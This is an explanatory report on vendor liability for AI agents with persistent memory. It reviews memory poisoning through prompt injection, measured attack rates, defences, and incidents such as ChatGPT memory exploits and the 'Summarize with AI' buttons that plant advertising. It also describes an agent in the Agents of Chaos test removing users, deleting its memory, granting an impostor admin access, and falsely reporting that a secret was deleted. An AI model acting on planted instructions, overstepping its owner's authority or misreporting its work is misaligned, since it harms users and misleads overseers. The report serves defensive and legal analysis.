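# Liability and disclosure duties for vendors of AI agents with persistent memory

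## How agents store memory and how it becomes wrong

An AI agent is software built around a language model, a program that generates text. Besides answering questions, it can open files, search the web, send messages, place orders and pay bills on someone's behalf. Many agents now have persistent memory, which is information they keep after a session ends and use in later sessions. A user who has explained their job, suppliers or diet once does not have to explain it again.

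An agent's memory is corrupted when it contains content that is false, stale, altered or unauthorised, whatever the cause. An agent that acts on corrupted memory can lose someone's money or files, or harm their health. Liability law determines who bears the loss, and disclosure duties determine what the vendor (the company that supplies the agent under its own name) must tell users and authorities. Both depend on technical facts, especially who or what wrote the false entry and whether anyone can still prove it.

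### From a remark to an action

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle outdated information. In one example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and asks for advice on gear.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four triggers for writing a memory: a direct order to remember something in the text the agent is reading, a standing instruction from the vendor to save whatever looks relevant, a conversation that grows so long that the software condenses it, and a finished job whose steps the agent writes up as a procedure for next time. Without a direct order, the model chooses what to keep and how to phrase it. The remark about cycling might become "commutes by bike".

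The agent stores a memory entry in a file or database outside the model, without changing the model's parameters. Often nothing checks the entry before it is saved. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically store content as soon as the model has produced it, and that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from.

Memory entries change after they are stored. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes maintenance software that compresses entries, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts between old and new ones. Merging entries can lose a detail, or keep it in a longer record that a later search no longer finds. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) counts this search failure as equivalent to losing the detail.

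Weeks later the user asks for a commuting plan. The software searches the store for entries that resemble the request in wording or meaning, and gives the model the best matches along with the question. The model produces an answer, or a command such as an order for bicycle parts. By now the system treats the entry as trusted knowledge, whatever its origin. *MemSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests, uses the term "action binding failure" for the dangerous case where remembered content becomes the recipient or another parameter of an operation without enough checking.

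### Where the memory sits

The simplest form of memory is a note that the user asks the agent to save. For example, a user of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can type "remember this" and Claude saves the item. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude also saves topics unprompted during a chat.

An older version of the same feature, which some business customers still have, writes a fresh summary of the user's conversations in the background every 24 hours and adds it to each new conversation. Users may not see everything such a system draws on. OpenAI warns that the memory summary it shows ChatGPT users may not include every detail.

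A searchable store keeps past sessions, or detailed notes on them, and the agent searches it when needed. Claude can search a paying user's old chats this way. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves, indexes daily notes for search instead of loading them at every turn.

Memory files load at the start of a session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a manual page for the programming agent Claude Code, describes instruction files that the user writes and "auto memory" that the agent writes. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory load. Anthropic tells users that the model treats both as context, not as enforced rules, and that it may pick one arbitrarily when two rules conflict. The agent may therefore not follow a correct line in a memory file, which weakens any argument that an injured user should simply have written a rule.

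Products combine these forms. OpenClaw keeps both daily notes and a compact long-term file, and a background process called "dreaming" condenses the notes into the file. A sentence in that file may have been rewritten several times since a person typed the original.

### Four ways for a memory to go wrong

Among the causes of wrong memories, security researchers have focused most on text planted by outsiders. This works through prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as an instruction. Language models are vulnerable because they read the user's request, the vendor's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email as one continuous sequence, and nothing in its structure marks which parts are commands and which are data. The effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, but the effect of memory poisoning, the deliberate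 corruption of memory by an outsider, lasts beyond it. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that a planted fact may come back weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with.

The attacker needs to succeed only once, and Dash and colleagues succeeded in about half of their attempts on two agent systems. Some planted content is a false fact that looks like ordinary business information. It contains no instructions, so a filter that searches for hidden commands would miss it.

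An agent can also corrupt its own memory without any outsider involved. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) compared 400 memories that models had written from two collections of test conversations with the conversation preceding each memory. Between 17% and 21% lacked support even after a wide search of the history. In one case, the model combined two separate facts into a claim the history didn't support. The history described a woman who aspired to found a sports academy and had a supportive circle of friends, but the stored memory said she was actively building the academy and her friends were backing that effort.

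Such shifts became more common as memories were rewritten. With Google's Gemma, one of the models, about 16% of newly extracted memories misstated whether an event was planned, uncertain or real. By the fourth round of consolidation, 78% did, although Liu and Zhao caution that other conditions also changed between rounds.

Liu and Zhao tested whether a second model could screen memories before storage. Depending on the model and method, the screen let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones. Closer checking can also reject valid memories. When they asked Gemma to confirm four extra details, all of them true, its acceptance rate for valid memories fell from 93% to under 3%. Anyone who argues in court that a vendor should have filtered out false inferences will have to specify a filter it could have used.

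Other memories are accurate when written and go stale. In the test by Chao and colleagues, the cyclist later mentions a broken leg without mentioning the commute. A sensible assistant would stop planning bike rides. Across 400 such scenarios, the best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a satisfactory response 55% of the time, and it did far worse when the question was phrased as if the old fact were still true. The test dates from May 2026, so later models may well do better, but one of its findings concerns the memory software, not the model. The best memory product tested usually retrieved the new information but left the old entry beside it, because it classified only 3.3% of the outdated entries it had recalled as needing a change. Similarity search makes this worse because a stale memory can remain highly relevant to the question, as *PACMI* (2026) points out.

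The remaining cause is a fault or update by the vendor. Anthropic announced a redesign of Claude's memory on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). On its help page, Anthropic tells users who think Claude forgot something in the move that they can export the old memory until 9 September, fifteen days after the announcement, and paste the missing part back in. This shows that Anthropic regarded loss as possible, though it doesn't prove that anyone lost anything. The remedy depended on users noticing in time.

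A memory design can cause harm even when no single update is bad. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 19 puzzles that it could solve perfectly without memory. They then had it store lessons from the correct solutions, rewriting its memory after each puzzle. Accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%, but stayed at 100% when the model processed all the solutions in one pass. The solutions were identical in both cases, so the rewriting schedule made the difference, and in a commercial product the vendor normally sets that schedule. This makes it hard to separate an agent's wrong inference from a vendor's faulty design, and a lawyer for the injured party will usually want to argue faulty design.

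### Why delay hides the cause

An agent may store a false memory weeks before it causes harm, which makes the fault hard to locate. Jiang and colleagues examined 467 wrong answers from an assistant with memory. They replaced the output of each stage with a correct version and checked whether that corrected the answer. This is close to the "but for" test, in which courts ask whether the harm would have happened without the fault. They traced 394 of the errors to a stage. Of those, 62% began before the answer stage, in retrieving memories (34%), writing them (18%) or updating them (10%), but all of them showed up in the answer. An investigator who starts with the answer and trusts the record it quotes therefore tends to blame the wrong step.

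Chance also makes it harder to tell what caused a failure, because a language model may respond differently to the same input. Jiang and colleagues also planted known errors, after which 267 answers turned wrong. Restoring the one correct fact fixed 209 of them. Another 55 either changed at random or also turned wrong after a harmless edit. A vendor could argue, with some justification, that a given failure might have happened anyway.

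Memory failures can be hard to trace even with good records. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, logged every operation of four memory systems and collected 160 failures that human annotators had already explained. They then gave an automated investigator the full log and the right answer. The best version, which used GPT-5.4, found the faulty operation in 46% of cases. A stronger model might do better, but the logs ran to tens of megabytes for a single history, and an injured user would rarely have such a log.

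Another approach starts with a harmful output and looks for the memories that caused it. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) deletes each memory that the agent had retrieved, runs the event again and checks whether the output disappears. In tests, combining this with a search for entries that contradict their neighbours removed most or all of the attacks. The method needs a list of what the agent retrieved at the time, or a way to reconstruct it. It also works less well when several memories contribute together. This can happen because an agent that acts on a false entry may record the outcome in a new one. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tracks such copies separately because the original is then no longer the only source.

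Ordinary retention rules can remove evidence of how a memory became wrong. In Claude, a memory survives the deletion of the conversation it came from, and Anthropic does not log the changes that individual members of a business account make to their memories. An investigator could therefore find a false entry with no conversation to compare it with and no log of who last edited it. Even a provenance record, which logs where each memory came from, when it was written and what later used it, can mislead. In Liu and Zhao's sample, the sources attached to a memory did not support it in 42.5% of cases in one collection and 51% in the other. In about three fifths of those cases, earlier conversation outside the cited passages did support it.

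### Who may have to answer

Six parties may be responsible when an agent's memory is wrong. The model developer trains the language model. A memory software supplier provides the database or plug-in that saves and retrieves entries. The vendor assembles and sells the agent. A deployer is a business that uses a vendor's agent to serve its customers or carry out its own tasks. The user gives the agent instructions and access, and may be able to correct its memory. If there is an attacker, they are the most blameworthy party and often the hardest to find.

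One company can hold several of these roles, as Anthropic does when it sells Claude directly. In other cases, the roles are split between companies. OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory* lists plug-in memory systems, and OpenClaw also lets the user have a separate model save important context, such as a small one running on the user's own computer. A false note might then come from a model the user never talks to, through software from yet another supplier. Deployers also have power over memory. When the owner of a business account switches off Claude's memory, the product permanently deletes the memories of everyone in the organisation.

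### Three invented cases

None of the following happened, though each stays close to something that researchers or vendors have described.

In case 1, a small firm's bookkeeping agent reads a forged invoice, apparently from a regular supplier, and stores its new bank account details. Three weeks later, the agent pays €18,000 into that account. This is memory poisoning. Lawyers call the firm's loss pure economic loss because it involves no injury or property damage. The firm is the deployer, so it may face questions about its own payment checks. Anthropic says Claude never saves financial account numbers to memory, even on request. The case therefore assumes a product without such a rule, and the firm's lawyer would ask why the product lacked one.

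In case 2, a consumer mentions a plan to back up an archive of family photos. The agent records that the backup has been done, the same error as with the sports academy. Some weeks later, the consumer asks it to free up disk space, and it deletes the archive, which was the only copy. No outsider was involved. The vendor may reply that the consumer gave the agent permission to delete files and could have corrected the note. The second argument assumes that the consumer knew the note existed.

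In case 3, a user has told an agent about a nut allergy, and for months the agent has ordered meals accordingly. Then a background update by the vendor removes the allergy from memory, and the next meal contains nuts and injures the user. Such reliance is realistic. Claude leaves health out of memory unless the user opts in, but Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives remembering a gluten allergy for meal planning as a reason to opt in. This injury is the most serious of the three cases, and it may also have the least evidence. Deleting stored entries one at a time and replaying the order would not reveal the cause, because the problem is a missing entry. Proof would require an earlier copy of the memory, and the vendor may be the only party that has one.

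## What experiments show about corrupted memory

Researchers have studied the forged invoice most closely of the three invented cases. Two early attacks, AgentPoison (2024) and MINJA (2025), showed that planted memories could steer an agent, but the attacker needed access to the agent or its memory store. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) call it impractical to assume such access. In the 2026 experiments, the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page.

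A planted memory does damage only if the agent stores it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it, so a high storage rate alone is weak evidence of harm. Researchers report separate rates for these steps, under names that vary from study to study.

### Three rates that multiply

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured all three rates in *Hidden in Memory* (2026). They hid text in 700 ordinary documents, including news articles, court filings, emails and computer code, and had assistants with memory process them. In 500 documents, the false memory was about the user's tastes, opinions or circumstances, such as a preference for a brand. In the other 200, it was about how the agent should do its work, such as where to send backups. They counted an attack as stored only if the saved note kept the attacker's meaning.

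OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories from the 500 documents about tastes and circumstances, and Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stored 95%. For instructions about work, which are more likely to make someone lose money or files, the rates were 91.5% and 81%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64% of the personal memories but only 6.5% of the work instructions. In all these tests, the model decided what to save. When separate memory software decided, GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75% for personal memories and 46.5% for work instructions.

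The researchers then opened a new session without the document and gave the agent another task. The memory software retrieved the false work instruction for 94% to 98% of related tasks, but for only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. When the agents received the instruction, they followed it in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues also followed the same planted instructions through the whole chain. Each row below covers 100 attempts with work instructions.

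| Model and later task | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, related task | 79% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.6, related task | 83% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, related task | 65% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, related task | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5, unrelated task | 85% | 20% | 11.8% | 2% |

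GPT-5.5 stored the instruction in about 80% of attempts, and its actions changed in either 65% or 2% of attempts, depending on what the user asked for next. The higher figure is the relevant one for the forged invoice, because a supplier's false bank details come up when the agent pays that supplier. Claude's total was low almost entirely because it refused to store the instruction. Its two 100% figures are based on three stored memories, and when the researchers put false instructions in its memory themselves, it followed 60% of them in related tasks.

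### The same model in different products

How many false memories an agent stores depends on its set-up as well as its model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently.

Dash and colleagues ran the same open model inside two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES. OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted content and later acted on 17% of what it had stored. HERMES stored 67% and acted on 65% of that. They call the second figure "retrieval success", although it counts changed behaviour. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

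Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to design. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. They add that saving and loading memory freely helps an agent with long tasks. A vendor would make the same point in its defence, but the study did not measure how much OpenClaw's more limited use of memory reduces its usefulness.

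*MemoryDojo* compares five memory systems over 155 task sequences, each containing one planted instruction. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, Graphiti stored the instruction in 98% of sequences but retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks, partly because its search returns short extracted facts that can omit the instruction. The agent acted on the instruction in 23% of the tasks where it was retrieved, or 8% of all later tasks. A-MEM, which searches whole session notes, stored the instruction about as often but retrieved it in 90% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 21% of all later tasks.

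Those percentages are per task. The A-MEM agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 46% of sequences. Tuning the planted text to each memory system raised A-MEM's figures to 44% of tasks and 71% of sequences. A vendor will prefer the rate per task, but the rate per sequence better reflects the risk to users, because a single bad payment is enough to harm them.

Ordinary use weakens the attack. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the attack changed at most 5% of later tasks. It never worked on one system, Letta, but on another, Memora, it still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences.

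Planted content also spreads to other memory entries. In about 40% of the tasks where A-MEM retrieved planted content, at least some of it came from entries the system had written or rewritten after the attack. Deleting the original entry would not have removed these later entries.

### Checks before storage

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve defences on 1,227 hand-checked cases and ten models. Without an attack, the models gave the right answer 94% of the time. With a poisoned memory and no defence, they gave the attacker's answer 63% of the time.

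Checking each new entry for consistency before storage cut the corruption rate to 20%, and having a language model judge each entry cut it to 18%. Combining checks at storage, a filter for unusual entries and a preference for reliable sources at retrieval cut it to 11%. None of these three defences lowered accuracy on clean tasks by more than one percentage point. The standard form of a filter that rejects statistically unusual text gave much less protection, leaving the corruption rate at 59%, and it cut accuracy on clean tasks to 61%.

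The consistency check worked best against a single openly harmful entry, where the attack succeeded only 5% of the time. Attacks succeeded 23% of the time when they spread the falsehood over several harmless-looking entries, and 28% of the time when the entry mattered only in a particular situation, such as preparing a month-end report. Such entries contain little that looks wrong when they are stored.

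*Utility Under Attack* (2026) notes that telling a false statement from a true one generally takes information from outside the text. For example, a filter that reads "the supplier's new account number is ..." cannot check the number without access to the supplier.

Filters built to find hidden commands therefore catch only some planted texts. The best of four that Dash and colleagues tried caught 68% of planted texts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. Another caught 23% and wrongly flagged 53% of harmless ones. Retraining two of the filters on memory attacks, and adapting the best one, brought little or no improvement. Torres and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to look for injected instructions, detected 85% of planted texts that gave blunt orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

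Torres and colleagues studied the trade-off between protecting agents and keeping them useful. They gave five agents, each run on four models, a simulated working week of emails, meetings and changing deadlines, then sent them false messages. The agents stored about 98% of the planted content, and the attack changed their behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

The strictest storage policy tested scores each candidate entry on seven points, including its source and its potential for harm, and has a second model check whether the text manipulated the first. With three of the models, this policy let in 15% of the planted entries on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, it let in 77%. For the agent with the fullest reported results, the defences lowered the score for matching the reference answers by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This loss looks small, but the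 test covered only one invented week and the attackers did not adapt to the defence.

A defense can become much less effective when the attack adapts to it. Pulipaka and colleagues used automated search to write better standing instructions against saving memories from documents. These cut Kimi-K2.6's storage rate for personal memories from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% after the researchers let the attack adjust to the new instructions. GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 0% to 3% in the same test. A simple hand-written warning hardly helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 95%.

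### Source labels and user confirmation

Other defences restrict what the agent may do with a memory entry, without checking whether it is true. The software records whether the entry came from the user or from outside, and the agent cannot make a payment or send data because of an outside entry until the user approves.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested the effects of corrupted memory on six models in late November 2026. Across 60 simulated sessions, an office assistant read documents, some planted with false supplier accounts or contact details, and later had to pay invoices or send reports. Without a defence, the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 93% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

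Merely showing the model where each entry came from cut the rate to 1% or less for four models, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra still failed on 15% of items and Llama on 67%. When the software enforced the rule itself, no attack succeeded on five of the models, and 5% succeeded on Llama. Those attacks all succeeded because the simulated user approved a false value, which Motwani had set to happen one time in ten. When the user approved half of the false values, 15% of attacks on Llama succeeded.

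Even without an attack, the protection reduced the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. The user had to answer one question or give one confirmation for each genuine fact from an outside document, the first time an action depended on it. After that, the software treated the fact as the user's own statement. With labels but no enforcement, the share fell further for the three most cautious models, to between 70% and 75%. Routine merging mixed the user's answers with untrusted notes, so the models asked the same questions again.

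Labels also made repair possible. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end, the labelled systems removed every planted item. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained because nothing linked them to their source. Motwani did not measure how many genuine memories the labelled systems also removed.

Other researchers report similar protection. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) permanently ties a memory entry's authority to its origin. Across eight models, no attack succeeded, and the agents carried out every legitimate action in the test. A rival defence that scored the content of entries let through 68% of indirect attacks, such as those that passed through the agent's own summaries. *SMSR* (2026) combines cryptographic signatures on entries with a majority vote among several answers, each based on a different selection of memories.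 It cut the attack success rate from 65% to 5%, with a usefulness score of 85%.

### Filters at retrieval

A filter can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them. Torres and colleagues had a model check each retrieved memory for instructions, contradictions and doubtful sources. Combined with the strictest storage policy, this screening cut the attack success rate to below 12% on average for three models and to 20% for Llama, whose storage check had failed badly.

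Just ranking trusted sources higher works less well. In tests by Gao and colleagues, it lowered the overall corruption rate from 63% to 52%. It helped against falsehoods spread over several entries, because such an attack can fail if one piece is missing, but barely helped against dormant falsehoods. *Utility Under Attack* reports that a ranking defence of this kind did no better than no defence.

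Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the side effects of four defences with no attacker present. A filter at retrieval discarded only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. Accuracy did not measurably change, though the margin of error leaves room for a drop of a few points. Running all four defences together used 4.5% more tokens, the units of text that vendors bill for.

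Average accuracy is a poor guide when one particular memory matters, as with the nut allergy in case 3. A filter that drops the allergy from a single meal order could injure someone without visibly changing the average. Automatic expiry carries the same risk. Motwani's system deleted unconfirmed outside entries after 20 sessions, and with the defence on, the needed detail was missing in 1% to 7% of requests. If the agent had learned of the allergy from a doctor's letter and nobody had confirmed it, such a system could delete the entry and cause the same injury.

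### What laboratory attacks leave out

These rates apply only once a planted text has reached the agent. The experiments don't estimate how often that happens to ordinary users, although people have attempted such attacks outside the laboratory. The 65% for GPT-5.5 is therefore not the chance that a customer will lose money.

Skilled researchers also write better attacks than many criminals would. Pulipaka and colleagues refined their planted text by automated trial and error on other models, and it got 91.5% of the false work instructions into GPT-5.5's memory. An older, simpler attack disguised as a user review got only 2.5% of them in. Criminals can run automated searches too, so the researchers' advantage may not last.

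Other simplifications make the laboratory figures too low. Motwani used fixed, simply worded texts and for that reason treats the results without enforcement as lower bounds. Even among these texts, wording made a difference. The five models other than Llama saved something from 12% of the planted documents that gave blunt orders, but from 53% of those that simply stated the false detail, as a forged invoice would.

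The results carry over to real products to some extent. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a selection of their attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked on each. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded, so the test shows that the method works on these sites, but not how often it works in general. The models they used date from spring 2026, but Motwani's tests on newer ones show that the problem remains. Without a defence, planted items later caused a wrong action in 43% of cases with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 41% with GPT-6 Luna.

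### Whether vendors could foresee the harm

The legal tests differ between Europe and the United States, but both sides in a lawsuit would draw on the same facts. Between May and November 2026, at least six research teams got agents to store falsehoods from ordinary content and act on them later. Microsoft researchers co-wrote *MemoryDojo*, so researchers in industry as well as universities knew of the problem. One of Motwani's tests, involving a false payout account for a supplier, closely matches case 1.

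A vendor whose agent paid a forged invoice in late 2026 would therefore struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it. The argument is stronger for a loss in early 2025, because most attacks known then assumed access that an outside fraudster would not have. A vendor can also cite its model's test results. An agent built on Claude Haiku 5.5, with 2% in Motwani's test, presents a different risk from one built on Llama 4 Maverick, with 93%.

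The poisoning studies are of little use in case 2, where the agent recorded a planned backup as a finished one. The consumer's lawyer would rely instead on Liu and Zhao's finding that models often store claims their conversations don't support. There is even less evidence for case 3, because none of these studies tests a vendor's update that deletes a vital fact.

### Whether a safer design was available

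For payments, the claimant's best evidence is the enforced source rule. In case 1, it would have added one question for the firm before €18,000 left its account. If the firm itself had given the agent the old account number, even labels without enforcement might have been enough. Motwani's test sometimes gave the six models trusted and untrusted entries side by side. In all 990 cases where a model relied on one of them, it relied on the trusted one. The lawyer could also cite OpenClaw and HERMES, which ran on the same model with very different results.

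The vendor has some good replies. Researchers published the main designs from May 2026 onwards, and Motwani's figures on the burden they place on users date from the end of November, so the date of the incident matters. Nobody has tested the confirmation step on real people. The burden of answering questions also grows with each outside fact the work depends on. But Motwani's rule applies only to actions such as payments, not to drafts, which limits the burden to cases where the stakes are high. For payments and for sending data to outsiders, the evidence favours the claimant.

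The experimental evidence gives less support to the argument that the vendor should have filtered out false content, because the filters missed many plausible falsehoods. Source labels would probably not have saved the photo archive in case 2 either, because the false note grew out of the consumer's own remark and the system would have treated it as trusted.

### Whether a user could have noticed

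The experiments offer little support for a vendor who argues that an attentive user would have caught the false memory. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the GPT and Kimi models sometimes recognised a planted instruction in their internal reasoning without necessarily telling the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more open. It explicitly refused in 42% of the cases where it saved no personal memory, and often explained why.

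Those warnings came when the attack failed. When it succeeded, Claude typically began its reply with "Memory saved!" and went on with the task. A user who had only asked for a draft letter might have found that odd, but would have had to remember it weeks later, when the harm occurred. By then the agent often appears to be doing what the user asked. Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically test whether reviewing or deleting memories protects users.

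A confirmation request gives the user a much better chance of catching a false account number, since it can show the new value and its source at the moment of payment. But Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer when the agent asked for it. A real bookkeeper might look up the account number in the same forged email. Motwani also cites field studies of browser security warnings, in which the share of people who clicked through varied widely and was sometimes high. If a firm approved the false account after such a request, the vendor could fairly argue that the firm shares the blame. The dispute would then depend on what the request showed and how many similar requests the bookkeeper had already approved that day.

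## Corrupted memory in products people use

The best-documented attempts to plant memories outside the laboratory come from ordinary businesses that want AI assistants to recommend them. In February 2026, Microsoft published a review of AI-related links that its security researchers had seen in email over 60 days. The researchers found 50 different prompts in which 31 companies instructed assistants to remember them, usually as trusted sources. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor.

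### Buttons that plant advertising

The prompts sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" and similar links. Most major assistants accept a web address with a prompt written into it, so a reader who clicks the link opens their own assistant with the company's text already in the input field. The text contains a request for a summary of the page, which the reader wants, followed by an instruction to remember the company. Some prompts also included whole sentences of marketing copy. Website owners don't have to write any of this, because a software package called CiteMET supplies the code. Tools of this kind are marketed with the promise that they will "build presence in AI memory".

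Such links make it harder to apply the source labels that did so well in Motwani's tests, because the outside text arrives in the user's own input field. According to *HackedGPT* (2025), a report by the security firm Tenable, ChatGPT submitted this text without waiting for the user. A vendor that relies on labels would have to label text from a link as outside content, even though it appears where the user types.

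Microsoft counted only attempts. It did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text or whether any recommendation changed, and it notes that the effect differed between assistants and over time. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, including one in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a biased recommendation. The count also leaves out buttons on web pages unless someone linked to them in an email, so it may understate how common the practice is.

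An injured customer could find these companies, unlike the forger in case 1, and might sue them as well as the assistant's vendor. Proving the loss would be difficult because a biased recommendation looks like an honest one, and the customer would have to show what they would have bought without it. If the vendor argued that the customer should have noticed, the customer would quote Microsoft's statement that users who suspected manipulation "wouldn't know how to check or fix it". The vendor would cite the same article's explanation of where Copilot users can view and delete their saved memories.

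### Two weeks on a live server

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of OpenClaw agents. The agents had email accounts, memory files and their own virtual computers, and they shared chat servers with their owners and with strangers. The damage was real but confined to the laboratory. Most of the incidents relevant here involved a single agent running on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

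In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent got it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and store a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added instructions disguised as holidays and a list of banned members. The agent removed people from the server, tried to get other agents to shut down, and passed the link to another agent unprompted. An owner who inspected the memory file would have found only a link to community rules. A provenance record would have shown when the agent stored the link, but not what the document contained when the agent acted on it, unless the agent saved a copy each time it read the document.

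Another researcher got the agent to delete its memory by adopting the owner's display name on the chat service. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent compared account numbers and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it had no access to that history and accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory, its settings and its records of dealings with people, and gave the impostor administrative access. An investigator would face the same difficulty as with the missing allergy in case 3.

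The agent also misreported its own work. A researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret, but it had no tool for deleting email. It instead reset the owner's local email setup, with the researcher's approval but without asking the owner, and reported that the secret had been deleted. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software. Another time, the agent removed researchers' names from its memory files and reported that the record was gone, although the current session still contained the names. The main error in Case 2 is of the same kind.

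A vendor could fairly object that the researchers removed ordinary limits by giving the agents unrestricted command access, in some cases with administrator rights, and letting them rewrite their own instructions. The agents also resisted many attacks, including instructions hidden in images and in encoded text, and several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures happen and did not try to estimate how often.

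### Whether customers have lost anything

Public accounts of customers losing money or files, or having their health harmed, because of a planted memory are hard to find, and none of the disclosures below contains one. This is weak evidence that no such harm has occurred, because victims may never trace it to a planted memory, and a firm that did might not disclose it. Accidental failures like those in cases 2 and 3 are even less likely to be reported, since most of these disclosures come from security researchers, who look for attacks.

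One entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents appears to be an exception. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) mentions data thefts that "had already occurred" before OpenAI repaired the flaw. But the database labels this summary as AI-generated, and Radware, the security firm that found the flaw, describes only its own demonstrations in its original account, *ZombieAgent*. The claim of actual theft is probably an error by the summarising software. Lawyers should read the underlying report before citing an incident database as proof of harm.

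### Reports to OpenAI

Researchers have published several accounts of flaws in ChatGPT's memory. *ChatGPT*, a post on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how text in an uploaded image, a web page or a document on a connected online drive could write false memories. Rehberger could plant dozens of entries at once, or delete everything the user had saved. ChatGPT did display a "Memory updated" notice, which the user could click to see the change.

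Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not treat it as a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that planted entries damage the integrity of a user's profile and affect every later conversation.

In June, Rehberger sent OpenAI a more alarming demonstration. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains how a web page could plant a lasting instruction in memory that made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed and every reply to an attacker's server. OpenAI blocked the leak in September 2024. It relied on a method Rehberger had first reported in April 2023. OpenAI had blocked that method in the web version in December 2023, then released Mac and Android apps with the same weakness.

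After the September repair, a website or document could still write anything into memory. The repair therefore protected users' secrets but would not have helped the firm in case 1. OpenAI could defend its priorities because stolen conversations are an obvious and immediate harm, and nobody had a complete cure for prompt injection. But Rehberger had also proposed partial cures in 2024. He recommended that once a chat contains untrusted text, ChatGPT either stop using tools automatically or let the user decide first. He also recommended that it always ask before deleting all memories. These are rough versions of the confirmation rule that Motwani tested in 2026. They weaken the argument that nobody had suggested a safer design by then, although Rehberger did not measure how well they worked or how much they would annoy users.

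As another safeguard, OpenAI had ChatGPT pass web pages to a separate model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's advisory TRA-2025-11, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, describes how a comment under a blog post or news article could bypass this safeguard by making SearchGPT pass instructions to ChatGPT, which then stored them as memories.

The advisory includes a log of the correspondence. On 23 December 2024, the researchers asked for a security contact, and an automatic reply referred them to Bugcrowd, a service companies use to receive reports of flaws and pay rewards. On 30 December, OpenAI wrote that joining its reward programme was the only way to get help. Later that day, a staff member confirmed that the researchers had the right address, and they sent the full report. On 3 January, OpenAI added someone to the conversation. The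 researchers then asked for a status update six times, the last on 16 March 2025, and the log contains no answer.

OpenAI had been easier to reach earlier that month. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* records that OpenAI accepted a related report by email on 10 December, the day Tenable first wrote. The reported flaw let links bypass a check OpenAI used to stop data leaks, because the check trusted every Bing link, including those that redirect to other sites. The log for that report also ends with unanswered requests, in March 2025.

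Neither log shows the situation today. By November 2025, Tenable had worked directly with OpenAI to fix some of seven flaws. One of the seven let attackers plant memories. Several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5, but the published demonstration of planted memories used the older GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether that attack also worked on GPT-5.

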